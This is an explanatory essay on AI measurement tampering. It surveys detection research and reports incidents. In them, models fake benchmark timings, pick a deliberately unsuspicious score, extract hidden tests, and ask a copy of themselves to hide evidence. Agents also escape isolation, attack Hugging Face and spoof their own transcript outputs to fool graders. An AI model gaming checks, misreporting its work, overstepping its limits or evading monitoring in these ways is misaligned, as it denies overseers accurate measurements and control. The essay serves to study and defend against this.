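Roger and colleagues argue that tampering may be easier to detect than other things an AI knows, partly because failed tampering tends to leave traces. If a thief hacks only one of two cameras, the footage from the two won't match. When honest work fails, by contrast, every measurement is usually negative. A detector might learn to recognise successful tampering from failed attempts, since the two have something in common.

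The results loosely fit this idea. Probing for evidence of tampering worked best on the vault code and the stories, where conflicting measurements usually mean that someone interfered. In the other two datasets, conflicts can arise innocently, as when an honest programmer overlooks a special case and the code fails one test but passes the rest. The function-correctness dataset was also much harder to predict, so it is unclear how much of its poor result comes from the lack of evidence of tampering.

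In an easier version of the stories, where honest plans didn't sound like tampering, the evidence-of-tampering and dirtiness probes were as good as the researchers could measure. But the evidence-of-tampering probe failed in another version, where each story stated outright whether the auditor would find conflicting results or other signs of interference. The probe could now learn to predict whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering instead of whether tampering had occurred, and the auditor finds no evidence when a fake succeeds. In effect, the probe had become the human simulator of the vault problem. Training the whole model from scratch to recognise the traces of tampering worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.9 to 0.95 in some variants.

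A capable predictor could well model what the overseer will notice, since this helps it predict the measurements. The method may therefore become less reliable as predictors improve.

It also needs examples of failed tampering to learn from, but a system under pressure to avoid suspicion will produce many convincing results and few conflicting ones. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the system to tamper carelessly in a safe environment. Either would supply traces, though they may differ from those the original system's own attempts would leave.

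Tampering attempts by outsiders can also mislead a detector. Suppose a burglar attacks the cameras and the AI successfully defends them. There are signs of attempted tampering, just as there would be if the burglar had succeeded, so a detector that looks for such signs could penalise the AI for defending the cameras.

### A different cause of agreement

Mechanistic anomaly detection offers the other reason for hope. When nobody interferes, the measurements agree because they all depend on the same diamond. Someone who fakes them has to reproduce this agreement in another way.

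Roger and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined robot, Rob, that understands only how the predictor works on trusted examples. Rob examines the calculation behind one measurement and tries to guess the others. In a real positive, Rob recognises the step where the predictor infers that the diamond is there, so it guesses that the other measurements are positive too. In a fake positive, the measurement comes from a step Rob has never seen, so it can't guess the others.

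Exclusion fine-tuning is a simple attempt to use this difference, and it did well only on the vault code. Even there, its success probably didn't come from the intended mechanism. When Roger and colleagues used only one part of the method, training the overall answer on everything except the untrusted positives, they got an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 for the full method. The experiments provide little support for the second hope, although they tested it only in a crude form.

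As in the vault problem, the predictor may not need to work out the truth. It could predict test results by checking only the lines that each test runs, without determining whether the whole program is correct.

### What fixed examples can't test

In all four datasets, researchers wrote the tampering or had GPT-4 write it. An important limitation, according to Roger and colleagues, is that no system in the experiments gained anything by evading a detector. If a developer trained a system on rewards filtered by one of these detectors, the fakes that the detector missed would earn reward, and training would make them more common. A detector that initially misses 4% of fakes could soon miss most of them. Roger and colleagues recommend testing this by training a system that has a reason to tamper.

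A simpler alternative is to ask a language model whether there was tampering, which is how GPT-4 supplied the true answers for the stories. Roger and colleagues expect this to fail in the cases that matter most, where the model contains information that people lack. Language models learn from human text, which has no examples of people correctly answering questions that were beyond them, so a model asked about the diamond might give the answer a person would give.

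Even a perfect tampering detector would only help people learn what the measurements can show. It could help them confirm that a power plant generated electricity last week instead of buying it elsewhere and reselling it, but not that a research project was on a promising path if they couldn't recognise good work before the project ended.

The vault results have had little independent replication. At least one outside researcher has trained and released a measurement predictor for the vault code. Others can build on it, but it doesn't confirm the detection scores.

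### Models with known quirks

A low score on these datasets is hard to interpret because the predictor may never have known the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by teaching models both a true answer and a false one. The models answer correctly when a question contains the name "Alice" and make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, the error is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, so for 13 + 24 the model accepts 37 with "Alice" and 47 with "Bob". The researchers trained eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

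They then trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's questions, the model's output is always the true answer, so a probe could learn to track either one. The two differ on Bob's questions, so testing there shows which one the probe learned. The same ambiguity makes it hard to train an honest reporter for the vault.

In the middle layers of the network, the probes mostly continued to report the truth. In later layers, closer to the output, their behaviour was less predictable. Mallen and colleagues measure success by how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovers:

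$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Here $A$ is the probe's AUROC. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels for Bob's questions, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's questions. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions, which overseers could check, and then tested on Bob's hardest questions. The best method recovered 75% of the gap on average, which corresponds to an AUROC of just under 0.8, given a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

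Results varied widely around the average. In the hard test, the same method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about the sentiment of a text but only 40% on science questions. Methods that learned without labels did worse. One of them, Contrast-Consistent Search, looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. It recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions, as its designers intended.

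Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of anomaly detection. They described each question by a list $x$ of the outputs of probes in every layer, and measured how far this list was from what was normal for Alice's easy questions:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the normal average and $\Sigma$ describes the normal variation. A change of 0.3 thus counts for more in a number that normally varies by 0.1 than in one that normally varies by 1. This distance told Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, although the detector had never seen an example of Bob.

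Part of this success may have come from the names. All the normal questions contained "Alice", so a detector could do well just by reacting to a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced "Alice" with a set of 16 names and "Bob" with another 16. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the names from the "Alice" set, and tested them only on hard questions with names not used in training. On every dataset but one, the extra names made detection no easier, and often much harder.

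Johnston and colleagues tested many kinds of detector on two models and found none that worked for every model and task. One method had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, average scores for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Detectors that could also learn from unlabelled test examples did modestly better than those limited to trusted examples. An overseer who wants to catch the first serious case of tampering would be in the harder position of having only trusted examples.

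Combining detectors may not help much, because the methods tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better ones. Some of the failures may reflect flaws in the test. In the science dataset, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even normal behaviour looked different between the two sets.

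Quirky models also make detection easier. They were taught the correct answers in training, whereas a model that predicts camera footage has to learn to identify thefts without being taught. The quirky models' errors come from simple rules, not from attempts to deceive.

### Knowledge that models don't report

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. The most effective technique was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model continue it, which often revealed the secret without any need to examine the model's activations. This technique works on a model that has merely learned to deny something when asked, but it may not reveal knowledge that the model can't put into words.

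*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to disclose what the main one knows. *MechELK* (2026) combines several tools for examining activations and reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. This figure has to be compared with how often the same tools indicate knowledge that the model doesn't have.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, makes this comparison. The method adapts a forensic test in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger reaction to it. Here, the model reads a question with several possible answers, and the researcher records its activations at each one. Averaging over a set $K$ of questions that the model is known to answer correctly gives a direction

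$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(x_{q,\text{correct}} - \bar{x}_{q,\text{wrong}}\right),$$

where $x_{q,\text{correct}}$ is the activation at the correct answer to question $q$ and $\bar{x}_{q,\text{wrong}}$ is the average over the wrong ones. For a new question, the option whose activation points furthest along $w$ is the one the model seems to recognise as correct.

Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The method still identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it was right only 28% to 40% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It also worked on a model trained to underperform, but after developers had used "unlearning" methods to remove the knowledge, the method's accuracy fell to the level for questions the models couldn't answer. It can therefore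 help to distinguish deliberate wrong answers from a lack of knowledge.

There is some evidence that the models themselves use this direction. When Dingeto added it to the activations at a wrong option, one model chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

An overseer might use the same method to check whether a camera in the vault shows the real room or a photograph. The experiments used exam questions and trivia with known answers, so the overseer would have to assume that the direction learned from them also works for a trick that nobody understands.

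A model can also react to tampering without reporting it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tampered with the output of 19 language models as they wrote, replacing each "the" with another word, such as "scarf". Each model then continued from the altered text, so part of its input was false.

In all 19 models, the words that followed the changed word became less predictable to the model itself. But the models stated that a word had changed in fewer than 0.1% of replies. They remarked that a word was out of place in between 1% and 46% of replies, depending on the model. Most replies became incoherent or repetitive. Models that commented on the odd word usually explained it innocently, for example as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question, and one apologised for a slip it hadn't made.

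Cetoli describes a gap between what the models register and what they report. The evidence that they register tampering is weak, because almost any text becomes harder to predict after a nonsensical word. A rise in surprise shows that the change affected the model's predictions, but not that the model represented it as interference. The tests also left out the largest models, and no model was asked whether anyone had altered its text.

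All these methods are more convincing for models that have no reason to hide their activations. Dingeto warns that a model trained to disguise what it recognises can defeat the test. He cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which optimising a model's activations against probes reduced detection to zero while the harmful behaviour continued. Developers could accidentally create the same pressure if they used a probe's output as part of the reward.

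## Measurement tampering by current AI systems

People and GPT-4 wrote the tampering in Roger and colleagues' datasets, but trained systems have also developed tampering on their own. Africa and Ting recall an early example from 2017, when Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated gripper on people's comparisons of video clips of its attempts to grasp an object. From the camera's angle, the gripper appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't.

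The people who judged the clips were misled into approving grasps that never happened. There is no sign that the system controlling the gripper represented the difference between a real grasp and an apparent one, and it couldn't explain its movements. Current language models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This gives researchers some evidence of what a model knew when it tampered with a measurement.

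### Falsified timings

Developers often test a model by asking it to make a program run faster. The timer is the sensor in this test, like the vault camera, and a low reading is supposed to mean that the program does its work quickly.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, falsified a timer reading in a test where it had to speed up the training of a language model. According to Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model, Mythos Preview moved the relevant work outside the part of the program that the timer covered. If the work takes 100 seconds and 99 of them fall outside the timed part, the timer shows a hundredfold speedup, but the program takes as long to run as before.

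Anthropic had not seen this trick in its tests before. It checks the full record of what the model did in every run, and it left runs that failed these checks out of the final scores. People also reviewed all the top-scoring runs. Anthropic reports an average speedup of about 52 times and treats anything above 4 times as equivalent to four to eight hours of work, so a few missed cases probably wouldn't have changed its conclusion. The model moved exactly the slow work out of the timed part, which suggests that it represented what the timer measured, but a habit learned in training could produce the same program.

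Another case in the system card gives more evidence of what the model knew, although the timer was accurate. After speeding up a program for a user, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran the same code. Its notes gave a stable median time of about 7.58 microseconds and described the repeats as "same code, lucky measurement". It still recorded a reading of 7.473 microseconds as a new best.

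That reading was about two standard deviations below the median. If the readings follow a bell curve, 160 runs of identical code have a 97% chance of producing at least one that low. The model altered no instrument, so this isn't observation tampering, but the record misleads readers in a similar way. Someone who sees only the new best will think the program became 1.4% faster, though the model's own notes show that it didn't.

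### How often models cheat

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 often gamed RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *Reproducing METR’s RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week student project, repeated one of the tasks and found reward hacking in all ten runs. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but an instruction more specific to the situation cut the number to three in ten. A language model judged which runs counted as reward hacking. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four situations and found that o3 showed this behavior by far the most, often after being told not to.

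METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a post in an advocacy newsletter, METR found cheating in 16% of the successful runs on its hardest tasks. By contrast, Anthropic reports in a September 2026 system card that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found incidents in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

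These figures are consistent with each other. Most everyday requests give a model little opportunity or reason to cheat, whereas a very hard task gives it both, and counting only successful runs further raises the share that involve cheating. The figures don't show how often models falsify measurements, because they combine tampering with other misbehaviour, such as finding the answers. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something. The catalogue shows that concealment happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

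### An evaluation that lost its measurement

Cheating can leave evaluators unable to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

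In the examples METR describes, the model obtained information about hidden tests and extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. It did not alter the program that checked its answers, so the program correctly marked them as right. But METR uses those checks to measure ability, and a correct answer no longer showed that the model could do the task.

METR therefore had to decide how to count the cheating runs. Suppose a model passes eight out of ten long tasks but cheats on five of the eight. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 60% if they are excluded, and 80% if they count as successes. Tasks of that length are beyond the model's time horizon by the first calculation and within it by the other two. The table gives these rates alongside METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

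| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate of the time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 60% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | 80% | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it could have. Excluding runs with cheating avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

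METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, published by Transformer, compares the results to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when a person is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots. METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

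METR knew that cheating had made its test results unreliable, as an observer might know that a camera is unreliable. It lost much of the information that its tests normally provide, and it said so instead of publishing a single misleading number. But METR could only account for the cheating it detected. It would have counted any cheating it missed as honest success, making even its lowest estimate too high.

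### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. This was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets, which the test's designers had not intended. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

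METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have received full marks by submitting these flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version had no such check.

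The agents therefore put most of their effort into getting past a check that didn't exist. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions and interfere with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, as an attempt to find information about how the scorer operated. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60% seemed mainly to be trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% to get solutions or the records of other agents' runs. AI systems made these classifications, and METR did not have time to check them in detail.

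An agent trying to falsify a measurement has a strong reason to learn how the measurement works. Some agents in the incident gave up their own chance of success to do this, ending their runs early and leaving behind small programs to report on the scorer as it ran. Most of these attempts failed, but one revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Agents also set off their own programs by accident and apologised to the others for the false alarm.

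The agents' tampering was technically skilled, but it rested on a false belief about the transcripts, and they didn't discover the error. They had little empirical feedback that could have exposed it, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run before it could see its score.

The agents even avoided some true information. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the correct flag without earning it, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look. This doesn't conflict with Good's theorem, which applies only to cost-free evidence. An agent that saw the flag expected its transcript to record this and the record to count against it later.

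### False outputs in the agents' own transcripts

In one project, AI agents did something close to corrupting their own evidence. An agent sends commands to a computer and reads the output, which is its observation. These agents developed a way to make a command return an output of their choice. METR found clear evidence of such false outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined.

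In one test, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. The agent received the same false output that appeared in its transcript, because the method let agents see only what was in the transcript. The agent was like the vault robot that tapes a photograph over the lens of the camera it shares with its reward program.

The agent had no false belief, however. It had set up the substitution itself, and when the false word appeared, it wrote that the test had worked. Another agent chose its false text in advance and responded positively when it came back. Both agents' stated reasoning fits their actions, which is good evidence that they knew which outputs were false and could discount them.

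A later model trained to predict such transcripts would not have this protection unless it noticed the preparations, because the false outputs would look like real results of the commands, much like the archived reports from a rewired camera. The incident shows agents falsifying what they observed, but it doesn't show a model damaging its own world model by learning from the falsehoods.

Some agents tried to change their records in a riskier way, by making the system that ran them reset. This would have wiped recent activity from their transcripts and returned their own memory to an earlier state. An agent that succeeded might no longer know that it had seen the flag or tried to hide that fact, except from messages it had left for others. METR saw no evidence that any agent had succeeded by 13 July, the end of the period it investigated.

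### Damage to the investigators' evidence

The falsified transcripts were also METR's main evidence about what the agents had done. All the false outputs METR found were small, obvious tests. METR thinks agents attempting something more ambitious would have left some intermediate cases, and it looked for subtler falsification but found none. It can't rule out that it missed some, since better falsification would be harder to detect and its automated search had missed some known examples.

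The transcripts were too long for people to read in full in the six days available, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, though about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on that same model. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. METR noticed no lies by its AI analysts but doubts it would have detected any.

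In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reasons for altering transcripts always concerned the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, likewise reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This matters for judging their motives, but a false output that would get past a scoring program may also mislead an investigator who reads the transcript a month later.

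### Stated reasoning as evidence of belief

Most of the evidence that these models knew the truth comes from what they wrote, and there is some reason to trust it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes tests in which models could use clues to reach an answer. When a model needed its written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from that reasoning that the model had used it.

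This finding is reassuring about complicated tampering, which a model can't plan without writing something down, but less so about tampering simple enough to need no written steps. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that researchers who examined the model's internal activity found it reasoning about graders without mentioning them in its chain of thought. In some cases, it planted false variables to fool automatic checks. A monitor that read only the chain of thought could have missed that the model was thinking about the grader.

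*Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes a test in which Mythos Preview gained access to the correct answers and used them to build unfairly accurate forecasting models. It could have submitted one with an error close to zero, but chose one with an error of 0.89 "so as to appear less suspicious". Even without that explanation, this behaviour would suggest that the model represented both its real position and what an evaluator would find believable. The evaluator would have seen a plausible score for forecasting ability that the model hadn't shown.

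Written explanations can be wrong without any intent to mislead. In another episode from its system card, Mythos Preview told a user that a training run had finished because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. Another time, a user asked it whether a piece of software accepted two messages in a row from the same sender. It confidently said yes, then just as confidently said no, supporting the second answer with an outdated quotation from memory. It didn't test this until the user asked, and then found that its first answer had been right. If a model can give contradictory explanations like this for a simple technical question, its account of why it changed a measurement may also be made up afterwards.

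Asking the model later doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that it more often follows developers' instructions to assert things it knows are false. If its answer agrees with the falsified measurement, the model could either believe the measurement or be knowingly repeating a false claim.

METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But OpenAI also reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a future model cheated much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to evade monitoring. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out whether it had.

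## Whether tampering harms factual learning as much as value learning

An AI system might learn the truth about the world without learning to pursue what its designers wanted. According to a well-known argument, training tends to produce this combination because the world corrects false beliefs but not bad values. The argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both worked at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky makes it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and Soares develops it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022).

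### The argument that reality corrects only beliefs

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. False beliefs cause failed predictions and failed plans.
2. Bad values cause no such failures.
3. Learning therefore makes different agents' beliefs converge on the truth but leaves their values loose.

Suppose a vault robot wrongly believes that a bolt will hold. When the door opens and the robot loses the diamond, it revises its belief. Another robot wants to sell the diamond instead of guarding it. It can predict every thief and camera image correctly, and nothing that happens in the vault will be evidence against its goal.

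The difference can be made exact. Let $p$ be the true probabilities, $q$ the robot's beliefs, $u$ its utility function and $a_q$ the action that looks best to it. Its false beliefs cost it

$$\text{cost}(q) = \max_a \mathbb{E}_p[u(a)] - \mathbb{E}_p[u(a_q)] \ge 0.$$

This cost is never negative, whatever $u$ is, so accurate beliefs help with any goal or at least do no harm. But if training changes the robot's values to a different utility function $v$, the robot picks the best action for $v$ and loses nothing by its own standard, although the owner, who wanted $u$, is worse off.

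Yudkowsky claims that reality doesn't "hit back" at a system that does well on the cases its trainers test but pursues something else outside them. The owner can still punish the robot for selling diamonds, which is consistent with this claim.

Soares compares good thinking to a valley that many training methods lead into, because they all teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately. Reasoning well doesn't determine a system's goals, and no similar valley pulls it towards the goals its designers prefer. He imagines a company that trains an AI both to stop convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely and to let operators shut it down. He predicts that as the AI becomes more capable, it will keep avoiding self-deception but start to resist shutdown, because being shut down interferes with almost any goal.

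Both authors support the argument with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants. It produced abilities general enough to take people to the Moon, but people also invented contraception. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, considers evolution a poor analogy for AI training, though he thinks a designer who had built early humans would still be surprised by what people now want. Other writers he discusses reply that humans are numerous and mostly still want children, so their values haven't drifted as far as the argument suggests.

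### The tampering objection

A failed prediction corrects a belief only if the learner finds out that it failed. A robot that has taped a photograph of a vault over its lens may be wrong about the vault every day without receiving an image that contradicts its belief. The premise that false beliefs cause failed predictions therefore holds only while the agent doesn't control the observations used to check its predictions. An agent that does control them might escape correction about facts as easily as about values.

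This objection is right about what can happen, but it doesn't show that tampering harms factual learning as much as value learning. An agent may have little reason to falsify evidence about facts, or may be unable to falsify enough of it.

### Who gains from a false reading

Suppose the robot itself wants to steal the diamond. It gets past the locks 90% of the time with an accurate view of the vault and 30% of the time without one. A guard with a working monitor then stops four out of five thefts that get this far. The table gives the robot's chance of success.

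| Robot's own view | Guard's monitor works | Guard's monitor shows old footage |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 18% | 90% |
| False | 6% | 30% |

The robot gains a great deal by misleading the guard but is worse off if it misleads itself. Yudkowsky relies on the same difference when he argues that no reward signal from people reliably shows whether a system did what they wanted, because the system can also get a high reward by deceiving or replacing them. On his account, tampering is one reason value feedback is weak, and an agent needs accurate beliefs to tamper successfully.

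If the robot and the guard share one camera, however, falsifying its feed raises the robot's chance of success from 18% to 30%. The robot would therefore blind itself in order to blind the guard. Factual learning can suffer as a side effect, even when the agent has no incentive to mislead itself.

### What one false reading leaves in place

A false belief usually has many consequences. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from Goodfire AI, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, gives the example of a model that has learned from its training data the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. When the model uses this rule in later work, its answer may conflict with other results, or a program that depends on the answer may simulate a bridge badly. The model can then trace the error and correct it without help from its trainers.

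Suppose the robot's belief that the bolt will hold has 20 independent consequences, each with a 10% chance of exposing the error. The chance that at least one exposes it is 88%. If the robot falsifies one of them, the chance falls only to 86%. By contrast, the guard might judge the robot by only a monitor and a scale, in which case a robot that falsifies both removes all the evidence against its values.

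The essay calls the laws of physics and logic "an omnipresent supervisor you cannot hack or escape". That is true of the consequences, but reports about them can be hacked. A delusion box that replaced every observation would hide all 20 consequences from the robot, although the thief would still take the diamond.

Some checks on a belief don't depend on sensors. Byrnes distinguishes testing an idea against new evidence from judging whether it is plausible and fits with what one already knows. A robot with a covered lens could still notice that two of its beliefs contradict each other, but it couldn't use that kind of check to find out which of two consistent stories about the vault was true.

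### Before and after the agent acts

An agent can't alter data that people recorded before it acted. A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from such data, while much of the feedback on its values consists of ratings of its own behaviour, and it can influence those ratings. In the usual order of training, timing therefore protects factual learning from tampering better than it protects value learning.

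But recorded text also contains much about what people value. A model can learn from old court judgments and advice columns that theft is wrong, and it can't tamper with those either. This protects the model's knowledge of human values, which is factual knowledge, but doesn't ensure that the model will act on it. Soares therefore says a model's skill at answering moral questions is not much evidence either way about how hard alignment is.

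The protection weakens as developers train on data that agents generate, since an earlier system may have falsified it.

### Beliefs that no plan depends on

An agent loses nothing by holding a false belief if the same action is best whether or not the belief is true. Suppose a robot's only goal is for its camera to show a diamond, and a thief has replaced the real diamond with a glass copy. The robot still believes the diamond is real, but this error never spoils its plans, because the glass looks just as good on camera.

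An agent's values thus affect which of its beliefs get corrected. A robot that wants a picture of a diamond will know a lot about lenses and lighting, but perhaps very little about the diamond itself, which its owner cares about most. If the owner asks whether the diamond is real, the robot may honestly give the wrong answer.

Training to predict observations narrows this gap because it corrects any belief that affects a forecast, even if no plan depends on that belief. False beliefs are most likely to persist when they matter neither to the agent's plans nor to anything it will observe.

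### Where facts and values are equally exposed

Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent is the clearest exception to the claim that false beliefs cause failed predictions, because it can use the delusion box to make every prediction succeed. But developers mostly train predictors on recorded data, which the predictors can't change.

Training on a system's own outputs is a more practical case. Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with paper and pens and come out knowing more mathematics, without receiving any new data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, also improved by playing against itself, because a built-in chess simulator always showed correctly who had won. The program Lean can check formal proofs in a similar way. No such checker exists for moral philosophy, macroeconomics or military strategy.

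A learner without an outside check needs good judgement of its own. Byrnes quotes Quintin Pope, a critic of Soares's argument, who says that a learner can improve on its own outputs only if it is better at telling good ones from bad than at producing them. Suppose a share $g$ of its answers are correct, and a check accepts correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. Among the accepted answers, the share that are correct, $g'$, satisfies

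$$\frac{g'}{1-g'} = \frac{g}{1-g}\times\frac{a}{b}.$$

If the learner trains until its answers match the accepted ones and then repeats the process, small differences between $a$ and $b$ add up. The table starts with a learner that is right 60% of the time.

| Check | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Correct after one round | Correct after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works well | 90% | 30% | 82% | 93% |
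| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Prefers convincing errors | 60% | 90% | 50% | 40% |

The calculation is the same if "correct" means "what the owner wants" and the check is the guard's approval. A learner that tampers with its check therefore damages its factual learning as much as its value learning. For instance, a model that forces unit tests to pass gets no better at writing working code.

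*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* suggests that even a corrupted test can make a model more capable, because a model that deceives a strict checker may become more skilled and persistent in the process. Similarly, if developers meant to teach a model weather records but gave it the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it would still learn something. These examples support the claim that general ability survives bad feedback, but not the stronger claim that a model's particular beliefs, such as those about the weather, will be right.

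Agents whose aims concern their observations are also at risk. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows a function of webcam images for which every world that produces the right images is safe for the people outside the picture. An agent that maximises a function of webcam images may lose track of the diamond once it has falsified the images, but it still needs accurate beliefs about anything that could remove the false ones.

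### How sturdy value feedback might be

Value feedback may be stronger than the argument assumes. Developers turn human preferences into a loss, just as they do with facts, and the training algorithm minimises either loss equally well. They can also keep adding examples of good behaviour, test a system in simulations and examine its activations, while the system has no such access to the developers. If this works, human feedback puts steady pressure on a system's values, as observations of the world do on its factual beliefs.

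The feedback only has to reinforce good habits during training, as Turner's objection about reward suggests, so it doesn't have to be safe for a powerful agent to maximise. If a guard penalises the robot each time it lies, the robot may become honest without caring about penalties. But the guard has to catch the lies, and someone has to notice when the penalties start to produce a robot that lies more skilfully. The evidence that person relies on can also be falsified.

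Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues for the opposite asymmetry. To align a system, developers need it to judge outcomes well, and judging is easier than acting. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. In practice, the part of a system that predicts human approval is often a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a much larger model. A system can also assume that an outcome is bad when it isn't sure, but it has to explore when it isn't sure how to act.

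These points are persuasive for outcomes that people can see. Almost anyone can judge that an empty pedestal is bad, even without knowing how to stop a thief. But if a photograph covers the camera lens, they all judge the wrong scene. Caution doesn't help much, since a good fake looks familiar. Millidge concedes that a reward model may have weaknesses that a stronger system could find by optimising directly against it.

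Byrnes suggests that the two sides picture different amounts of supervision. People can have opinions about things they can't do. He doesn't know how to make a deadly plague, for example, but he is against making one, so a system could learn his preference before anyone had the ability. Learning preferences this way may be enough while people review each new discovery an AI makes. He is more pessimistic about systems that keep developing new ideas and options on their own, because each new idea or option changes the situations in which the system has to apply its old values.

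A commenter on Byrnes's review said that language models receive a far more detailed account of human values than evolution gave humans. The commenter also expected progress to be gradual enough for developers to correct each generation's faults before building the next. Byrnes answered that he was worried about a shift to AI that learns without limit and without people supplying new data or methods, and that this shift had not yet begun. The good behaviour of models in early 2025 therefore couldn't settle the question. That is a fair point about the evidence, but it also makes his prediction hard to test in advance.

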